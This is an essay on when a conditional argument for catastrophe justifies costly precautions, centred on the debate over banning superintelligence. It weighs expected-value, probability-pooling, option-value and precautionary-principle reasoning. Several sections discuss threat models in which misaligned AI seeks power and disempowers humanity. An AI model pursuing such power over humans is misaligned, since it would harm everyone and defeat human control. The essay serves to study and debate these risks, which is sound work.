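# When a conditional argument for catastrophe justifies costly precautions

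## The form of the argument and where people disagree

In a conditional argument for catastrophe, someone urges a costly precaution against a disaster that is likely only if a disputed hypothesis is true. The people who would have to pay often reject the hypothesis, and they may have to decide before anyone can test it. Such arguments have a long history in environmental policy and public health. The most far-reaching current example concerns artificial intelligence (AI). With H for the hypothesis and C for the catastrophe, the argument runs:

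1. If H is true, C is very likely.
2. C would be an immense loss, perhaps a permanent one.
3. So people should pay for the precaution now.

Neither premise includes the claim that H is true, or even probable. The argument therefore needs a further principle to get from the size of the loss to a duty to pay for precautions, and the best candidate is a rule of safety engineering. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a paper on AI, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals would fail in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the danger at about one in 100. With seven lives at stake, even the possibility that the engineers were right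 was reason enough to wait for warmer weather. But delaying a launch is cheap, and a rule about when to take a danger seriously doesn't show that a very expensive precaution is justified. If the rule is used to justify such precautions, the reasoning starts to resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state their argument in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task. The condition in the title, that somebody builds it, is the event that the precaution would prevent, through a treaty like the one MIRI researchers drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*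 (2025). The disputed hypothesis, H, is that AI trained by present methods will have goals hostile to human survival. It comes from a longer sentence in the book, which limits the claim to machines built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares believe H because engineers grow such systems without being able to choose what goals the systems end up with.

### The probability of the catastrophe

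A high probability of catastrophe given H is compatible with almost any overall probability. The two are related by

P(C) = P(H) × P(C given H) + P(not H) × P(C given not H).

Suppose P(H) is 0.001, P(C given H) is 0.95 and P(C given not H) is 0.00001. The case where H is true contributes 0.00095 to P(C) and the case where it is false contributes about 0.00001, so P(C) is about 0.00096, a little under one in a thousand. Catastrophe is very improbable overall, even though it is almost certain if H is true. A second person who accepts both conditional figures but sets P(H) at 0.5 gets a P(C) of about 0.475, roughly five hundred times as high. These two people disagree only about P(H), so arguing about how lethal the danger is won't settle their disagreement.

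In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same formula to examine expert reassurances, such as the safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider. In their version, the condition is that the expert's argument is sound. If a report gives the probability of a disaster as one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one in a thousand chance if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. For extremely high estimates, they note, the possibility of a flaw lowers the probability instead.

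*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 10% chance of being killed by AI if it is, should put the overall chance at about 82%, which is still an emergency. Moderate doubt about the reasoning therefore does little to weaken the case for a precaution. The figure comes near zero only if H itself is very improbable.

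Both P(H) and P(C given H) also depend on how H is worded. Misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended, comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. If H means only that future AI will be misaligned to some degree, H is close to certain and the danger given H is small. If H means that AI will care so little about human beings that it would permanently push them aside, the danger given H is high, but H needs a far stronger argument. An advocate who uses the mild version to defend P(H) and the severe version to defend P(C given H) has not established the product of the two.

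### Four points of dispute

A precaution is justified only if H is probable enough, catastrophe is likely to follow from H, the precaution works, and its burdens don't outweigh the protection it provides. People can reject any one of these conditions and accept the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* retells an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the land animals that drink there. Some scientists think the lake will die without the compound and survive with it. Others expect it to recover by itself, so the treatment would harm the animals for nothing. A third group expects the lake to die either way, which gives them reason to oppose the treatment even though they share its advocates' fear of losing the lake.

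For AI, Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the case for danger premise by premise and assigns a probability to each. Thorstad restates it as six claims about the world by 2070:

| Premise | Claim | Point of dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | Powerful, goal-directed AI will become feasible and affordable | Whether anyone will build it |
| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build it | Whether anyone will build it |
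| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Whether H is true |
| Power-seeking | Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways | Whether H is true |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power | Whether catastrophe follows from H |
| Catastrophe | That loss will be an existential catastrophe | Whether catastrophe follows from H |

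None of the six is about the precaution. A reader could accept them all and still oppose a ban on superintelligence because they believe governments could not enforce it. Yudkowsky once came close to that position. In April 2022, in a post presented as an April Fool's joke, he wrote that survival was "unattainable", and if that were so, no treaty would be worth any expense. The 2025 book combines a similar pessimism about superintelligence with the claim that its creation "can yet be prevented", and the case for a treaty needs both. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also separates the two. Four of its key points concern the danger, and a fifth is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

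The step from H to catastrophe is also disputed. Kraus grants for the sake of argument that a superhuman AI might be misaligned, but objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and billions of other AI agents might resist a takeover by any one system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those other agents on the human side. Here they rely on H again, since they assume that the other systems are misaligned too. So the probability of catastrophe may be quite different depending on whether one system is hostile or all of them are.

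### Whether anyone will build it, and what it would do

People who doubt the AI argument often conflate two claims, that superintelligence will never exist and that it would be harmless if it did. The psychologist Steven Pinker mainly argues the first in an exchange with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He sees every intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics, and that nobody has a good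 argument for a ceiling just below human ability.

Recent progress favours Alexander here. Pinker's point about the nature of intelligence may also matter less than it seems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that the worry does not require a unified general intelligence. Systems far better than people at the particular tasks useful for gaining power would be enough.

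Thorstad objects to a different step, the claim about what such systems would want, and his objection would stand even if superintelligence arrived next year. He separates three claims that discussions of AI risk tend to merge: that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the third supports the argument, and it does not follow from the first two. Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The analogy shows that the inference fails for any agent with ordinary scruples. According to H, AI trained by present methods will not have such scruples. Thorstad has therefore shown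 a gap in the case for H without showing that H is false, and he does not claim to have done more.

People who doubt that superintelligence is possible and people who expect it to be friendly both reject the argument for a ban, but their complaints about the ban differ, and the first group has less to lose from it. If superintelligence is impossible, the only losses are the cost of enforcement and any ordinary computing the ban restricts by accident. If superintelligence is possible and would be friendly, the ban also prevents perhaps the most useful invention in history.

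### One uncertain person and a divided public

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he says the number is not precise and reflects how many basic questions remain open. As a single uncertain person, Irving can put his own probabilities into the formula, weigh the result against the downsides of a pause, and reach a decision. He has decided that development should pause now.

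Alexander and Pinker would not agree on any value of P(H). According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, while Pinker calls most of the scenarios "preposterous". Averaging their figures would not produce a value they both accept, because each thinks the other's figure rests on a mistake. They lack a shared premise, a claim accepted both by the advocates of a precaution and by those who must decide on it or pay for it. If a government acts on Alexander's estimate, Pinker has a complaint that Irving could not make against himself, because Pinker would be paying for a reason he thinks is false.

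Most of the other premises seem to be shared. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and classify each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were contradictory, mainly because of conflicting forecasts and causal claims. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Still,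 the pattern suggests that appeals to the horror of extinction will persuade few opponents, because most already agree that extinction would be horrific.

People who disagree about whether H is true may still agree that it has at least a 1% chance of being true, and that weaker premise is enough to justify some precautions. Irving in effect argues that everyone can accept that experts are divided and will stay divided until it is too late to change course, so people must act under uncertainty. But someone who finds the scenarios preposterous will not accept even the premise that the debate is unsettled.

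### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists classify situations by what the decision-maker knows, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability, as at a roulette table. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Hansson's lake is an example. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

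The AI argument falls mostly under uncertainty, because everyone can describe the outcome but no one has a probability that the others must accept. Carlsmith warns that his own figures are subjective probabilities for imprecisely stated claims in an argument of many steps. The argument also involves some ignorance, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can anticipate. Price thinks critics make too much of the missing statistics. He points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers routinely work with contested figures drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. He is right that a choice has to be made anyway, but decision-makers have less reason to act on rough figures if they don't trust the source.

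### The Rio and Wingspread statements

Governments and campaigners wrote precautionary principles for situations like this, in which a threat is grave and its causes are disputed. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Doubt about H is therefore not enough to block a precaution. But the principle does not require any particular measure, and opponents may still object that a precaution would not work or would cost too much.

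The second statement came from 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met for a weekend in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Under this statement, the harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the precautions need not be cost-effective. The statement does call for an open, democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

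Both statements leave open how plausible a threat must be before it counts as one. If hostile AI is plausible enough and a government extends the two principles to it, advocates of a ban on superintelligence would still have to show under the Rio wording that the ban was cost-effective, while under the Wingspread wording the companies would have to show that what they were building was safe.

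## Expected-value calculations and the probability at which a precaution pays

Decision theorists usually compare expected losses to decide how plausible a threat must be to justify a precaution. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one in ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, so someone who cares only about the average result would pay up to $100 to remove the risk. For a conditional argument for catastrophe, this comparison gives a break-even probability, the value of P(H) above which a precaution is worth its cost.

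### The break-even rule

Let p stand for P(H), q for P(C given H) and L for the loss if the catastrophe happens, and assume that there is no catastrophe if H is false. The expected loss is then p × q × L. A precaution that removes a share e of the risk saves p × q × e × L, and it costs K. It might also bring about an opposed catastrophe, one that would not have happened without it. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence could start a war between nuclear powers, for instance. Let r be the added chance of such a catastrophe, and assume it would be as bad as the one people fear. The precaution is worth taking if

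p × q × e × L > K + r × L,

which is the same as

p > (K/L + r) / (q × e).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose q is 0.9, e is 0.5 and K is 1% of L. If the precaution carries no danger of its own, the break-even probability is 0.01/0.45, or about 2.2%. If r is 1%, the break-even probability doubles to about 4.4%, because a 1% chance of starting the war adds as much to it as the whole cost of the precaution does.

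Suppose again that two people disagree only about p, and that r is zero. The one who sets p at 0.5 should be willing to pay up to 22.5% of L, and the one who sets it at 0.001 should pay at most 0.045%. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the precaution's value. Arguing about q can change that value more for an audience that accepts Kraus's point about intelligence and power, since someone who puts q at 0.01 could raise it a hundredfold.

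The expected-value rule considers only average outcomes. Someone who follows maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would not use p. Other critics think p does not exist. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that putting probabilities on events like "our subjection to robots" misleads everyone. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper on how US regulators should handle such threats, replies that people still have to make decisions even if they decline to bet. Passengers who say nobody could put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, so they must think an attack very unlikely.

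Likewise, a government that decides by expected value and rejects a precaution with a break-even probability of 2.2% is acting as if p were lower than that. It only needs to judge whether p is above or below 2.2%. Irving's estimate of roughly 50% is so far above 2.2% that its imprecision hardly matters. When the result depends on a tiny and uncertain probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies publish their qualitative reasons alongside the numbers.

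### Combining two people's probabilities

A government that acts for both people could try to merge their figures. The obvious way is to average them, which gives 0.25. Another is to take the geometric mean of their odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 0.001 is odds of 1 to 999. The square root of the product is about 1 to 32, which is a probability of about 0.03. With q, e and K as before, the most that the precaution could be worth is:

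| Value of p | Most worth paying if r = 0 | Most worth paying if r = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (the believer) | 22.5% of L | 21.5% of L |
| 0.25 (average of the probabilities) | 11.3% of L | 10.3% of L |
| 0.03 (geometric mean of the odds) | 1.4% of L | 0.4% of L |
| 0.001 (the doubter) | 0.045% of L | nothing |

The precaution costs 1% of L. If it carries no danger of its own, it passes the expected-value test whether the probabilities are pooled by the average or the geometric mean. If it carries a 1% danger of its own, it passes only with the average, so whether to adopt it depends on the pooling formula.

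*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the community blog LessWrong, argues for averaging probabilities. If one of several experts is right and nobody knows which, the average is the correct figure to use. Taking the geometric mean of the odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Another reason to average is that expected losses are proportional to p, so someone with the average probability would pay exactly the average of what the believer and the doubter would pay. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, averaging is also the most widely used method in fields such as meteorology and medical diagnosis,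 and it often outperforms more sophisticated methods.

The weakness of averaging the probabilities is that it almost ignores very low figures. If the doubter's figure were one in a billion, the average would still be 0.25. One reader of the LessWrong essay imagines a lottery in which nine people correctly put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in a hundred, which makes the tickets seem worth buying. Other readers report that on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) has consistently been more accurate than averaging the probabilities. Those questions all had checkable answers, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for something like H.

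Dietrich and List (2016) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, but not as a way of finding the truth. Geometric pooling can be justified as a way of finding the truth when people hold the same information. When each person holds private information, multiplying is better. If two experts start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 25%, their combined probability should be 10%. Alexander and Pinker mostly argue from the same public evidence, so multiplying would count that evidence twice.

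A government that wants to treat its citizens equally therefore has a reason to average, and one that wants the best estimate has some reason to use the geometric mean. With either method, people can move the result toward their own view by exaggerating. If the government averages, a believer who reports 0.5 guarantees a result of at least 0.25, whatever the doubter reports. A doubter who reports one in a billion pulls the geometric mean down to about 0.003% and in effect has a veto.

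### Waiting for evidence and keeping options open

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting. If evidence about H is coming, people can also wait for it, and waiting has a value of its own. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out in 1974 for building projects that destroy a natural site. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the argument in a two-period model.

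Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam that would earn 10 in the first period. In the second period, the dam would be worth either 100, with a probability of 70%, or −150, with a probability of 30%, so its expected value for that period is 70 − 45 = 25. If the government will learn nothing before then, building now is better, because it is worth 35 and building later is worth only 25. If the government will know by the second period which case it is in, it can wait and build only if the dam would be worth 100. Waiting is then worth 70% of 100, or 70, which is twice as much as building now. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between 70 and 25 quasi-option value, and an analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average leaves it out.

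The argument still allows irreversible projects. If the dam earned 50 in the first period instead of 10, building now would be worth 75 and be the better choice.

For a disputed catastrophe, the reasoning can favour either side, depending on whether the harm or the precaution is harder to undo. If the harm is permanent and the precaution can be lifted later, people have a reason to take the precaution before the evidence is in. They have a reason to hold off if the precaution is permanent and the harm would be slow or repairable. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence say that extinction is irreversible. Opponents can answer that if a ban delays better medicine, the deaths of people waiting for it are irreversible too.

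A temporary pause may be worth its cost when a permanent ban is not. With q still at 0.9 and e at 0.5, a ban that costs 20% of L is worthwhile only if p is above 44%. Suppose that a pause costs 1% of L, that research during the pause will reveal whether H is true, and that the ban follows only if it is. If H is true, the ban has a net benefit of 45% − 20% = 25% of L, so the pause is worthwhile if p is above 4%. Someone who sets p at 10% should therefore reject the ban but support the pause, while the doubter, who sets p at 0.1%, should still reject both.

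The case for waiting depends heavily on whether research can settle the question in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone builds, from dependent learning, where only building produces it. Biologists can study the plants in a valley without flooding it, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, and the prospect of learning is then a reason to do some drilling. People disagree about which case applies to AI. If studying today's weaker systems can show whether H is true, a pause is a good time to do it. If only a full superintelligence can provide the answer, nobody will learn it during a pause, and if H is true, building the system to find out would probably cause the catastrophe.

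Later economists found that even independent learning does not always favour caution. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the effect depends on the shape of people's preferences. People who expect to know more later can also expect to respond better then, so they may need less protection now. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this to pollution that accumulates and found that the prospect of better science calls for more prevention today only if people's prudence, meaning their urge to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Option value therefore supports precaution less strongly than it first appears to, unless the harm is irreversible and the precaution can be undone.

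These models also assume a single decision-maker who can wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work people do. If one rival's system destroys everybody, the other rival dies too, so waiting protects nobody. The loss from catastrophe lowers the payoffs for going first and going second equally, so it cancels out when a player compares them, leaving only the prize for winning. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which both players deploy at an expected loss.

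The result depends on the assumptions that the rival will race whatever one does and that the winner takes nearly everything. Tan notes that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), set before the race begins, has a stable outcome in which both sides hold back if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. In the break-even rule, e is close to zero for a company that pauses alone, so even a believer may find that the pause isn't worth its cost. A treaty could make e much larger.

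### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts money values into this kind of calculation using the methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. The agencies start from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest figure, and its main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million.

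Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, at a total cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. The benefit is about $517 billion if we count only Americans who are already alive. The benefits are more than twenty times the cost if the reduction is 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount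 rate is 3%.

The value of a life and the discount rate come from government practice, and for their main result Shulman and Thornley chose values that work against their conclusion. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error in that judgement, but not for a large one.

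Shulman and Thornley take their estimates of the danger over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. The AI figure is a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives multiplied by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. If the AI danger were zero, the total would be about 0.8% a decade, and the measures would have to remove about an eighth of it, rather than about an eighteenth, to reduce the danger by 0.1 percentage points.

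Most of the programme could probably still be justified. The pandemic measures don't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics as bad occur about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. People who reject every claim about hostile AI can accept this reasoning.

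AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the total cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it reduces the danger by only about one part in 65,000. Even the doubter who sets p at 0.001 should support the research if the catastrophe would come within the decade and the research removes about 2% of the risk. A case for funding AI safety research therefore does not require agreement about H, but it does not justify a ban, which would cost far more than $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley list slowing down technologies that pose only very small risks among the policies that voters would not accept. They argue that such policies would follow from giving overwhelming weight to the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing, because L then becomes so large that almost any cost looks small by comparison.

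### How much to spend on AI alone

The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. At that rate, the believer in the earlier example should be willing to pay 22.5% of $10 million, or $2.25 million, which hardly anyone has. Simply multiplying the risk by the value of a life fails for sums this large because each further dollar people give up matters more to them as they get poorer.

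Jones allows for this. In the model, a typical person divides income for a decade between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk at the end of it. The baseline assumptions are that the danger is 1% if nobody spends anything, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. Optimal spending then comes out at 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

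| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| The danger is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The danger is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending could remove at most a fifth of the danger | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, including a risk of catastrophe between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

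These percentages look too high given the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per American. In the baseline, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The March 2025 draft measures spending in decades of income but the value of a life in years of consumption (180). If both are measured in years and the other baseline values stay the same, the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk is above roughly 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the right amount for a risk of 10%, not 1%. The simulations have the same problem. The published chapter by Jones still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most scenarios.

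With that correction, the model is less useful for avoiding the dispute about H. Very large spending is still reasonable for purely selfish people if the danger is 10%, but at 0.1% optimal spending is zero even in the uncorrected version.

The doubter who rejects Jones's spending might still support Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion, since the two papers make different assumptions about how much each dollar reduces the risk. Under Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion on AI would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction twenty times as large from the same sum. Their spending covers three dangers, some of which have cheap remedies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But neither paper derives its figure from a record of what safety spending has achieved, and a twentyfold change in e affects the answer as much as the same change in p.

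### The benefits that a ban gives up

In the models above, K covers only the cost of enforcement or research, but a ban also gives up the benefits of superintelligence if it would have been safe. If people would get a benefit B from superintelligence whenever there is no catastrophe, a ban that stops it with probability e has an expected loss of e × (1 − p × q) × B on top of K. In the original example, with r at zero, the break-even probability rises from 2.2% to about 12% if B is a tenth of L, and to about 57% if B is as large as L. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the ban because they expect different benefits from the technology.

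In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper, Bostrom makes B enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something and 170,000 people do so every day. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone, then launching lengthens the average life as long as

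(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as x is below about 97%.

In the terms used above, L is 40 years and B is 1,360 years. Even someone certain of H should then oppose the ban if q is 0.9, because a 10% chance of living 1,400 years gives a higher expected lifespan than a certain 40. Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom concedes that most would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Later versions of the model give each extra year less weight than the one before. The 97% limit also depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

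Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. Delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. For most combinations of initial danger and speed of safety progress, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is short when progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to the distant future lengthens the best delay, unless life after a successful launch would also be much better, in which case it can shorten the delay.

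A more detailed version assumes that safety work goes fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. This is dependent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense, and Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing just before full deployment. In a further version, developers start with no idea whether the danger is 1% or 99% and run repeated safety tests. They do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The benefit depends on whether they are willing to act on a failed test.

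In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that a full answer would need factors the paper leaves out, such as the risk to humanity's whole future. Counting future generations would make L far larger and generally favour longer delays. Among people alive today, the old and the sick have more to lose from a pause than the young and healthy because they have less time to wait for a cure.

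Bostrom's calculations do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, although he presents the paper partly as a reply to them. In his model, never launching is the best choice when the initial danger is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the danger is that high. They want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So they and Bostrom could accept the same equations and still differ by decades on when to launch, because they disagree about how likely H is and how fast research can make AI safe.

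## Precautionary principles and how much evidence they require

Nobody can use the break-even rule without some value for p, and people like Alexander and Pinker will not agree on one. A precautionary principle has a verbal standard in place of the number. This is its evidence condition, which sets how well supported a threat must be before the principle applies. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, write the common core of such principles as

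E & D → R.

Under a precautionary principle, people should take a remedy (R) if the evidence for a threat meets one condition (E) and the threatened damage meets another (D). A 1990 British government white paper, for example, called for prompt action (R) where there are "good grounds for judging" (E) that delay may have irreversible effects (D).

How demanding a principle is depends on what fills the three places. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* gives two candidates for E: that precedents indicate that a technology causes the damage, or that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that it doesn't. A principle that required precedents could never apply to superintelligence, because there are none, while almost any new invention would meet the weaker condition. In *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*,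 Turner and Hartzell object that every form of the principle is vague, and the Rio wording is certainly vague about how much evidence it requires.

### Maximin, regret and the dying lake

Some philosophers treat the precautionary principle as a rule for choosing without any probabilities at all. An early candidate was maximin. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, three groups of scientists disagree about what iron acetate would do. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to land animals as −5, the possible results are:

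| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies either way | Worst result | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first figure as 5, but the regrets it lists are correct only if the figure is −5.)

Someone who follows maximin compares the worst results and leaves the lake alone, because −12 is better than −17. Someone who follows minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If only treatment could save the lake, doing nothing gives −12 when −5 was available, a regret of 7. If the lake would have recovered anyway, or was beyond saving, treating it costs 5 without changing the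 outcome, a regret of 5. Since 5 is less than 7, someone who follows minimax regret adds the iron acetate.

Maximin and minimax regret both sound cautious, but they give opposite advice about the lake. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, sides with maximin because taking precautions, for him, means avoiding the worst outcome, which here is a dead lake with sick animals around it. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by taking a precaution. They also favour "dual purpose" policies, such as climate measures that improve the local environment even if they do little for the climate.

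Maximin can favor rejecting a treaty against superintelligence, even though extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Some opponents expect the treaty to fail because one country will build the machine in secret. If they are right, everyone dies after making the sacrifices the treaty requires, which is slightly worse than dying without having made them. A strict follower of maximin would then reject the treaty, just as they would reject iron acetate for a lake that dies either way. To defend the treaty with maximin, its advocates would have to rule out failure, or argue that the two ways of dying are equally bad and choose by comparing the other outcomes.

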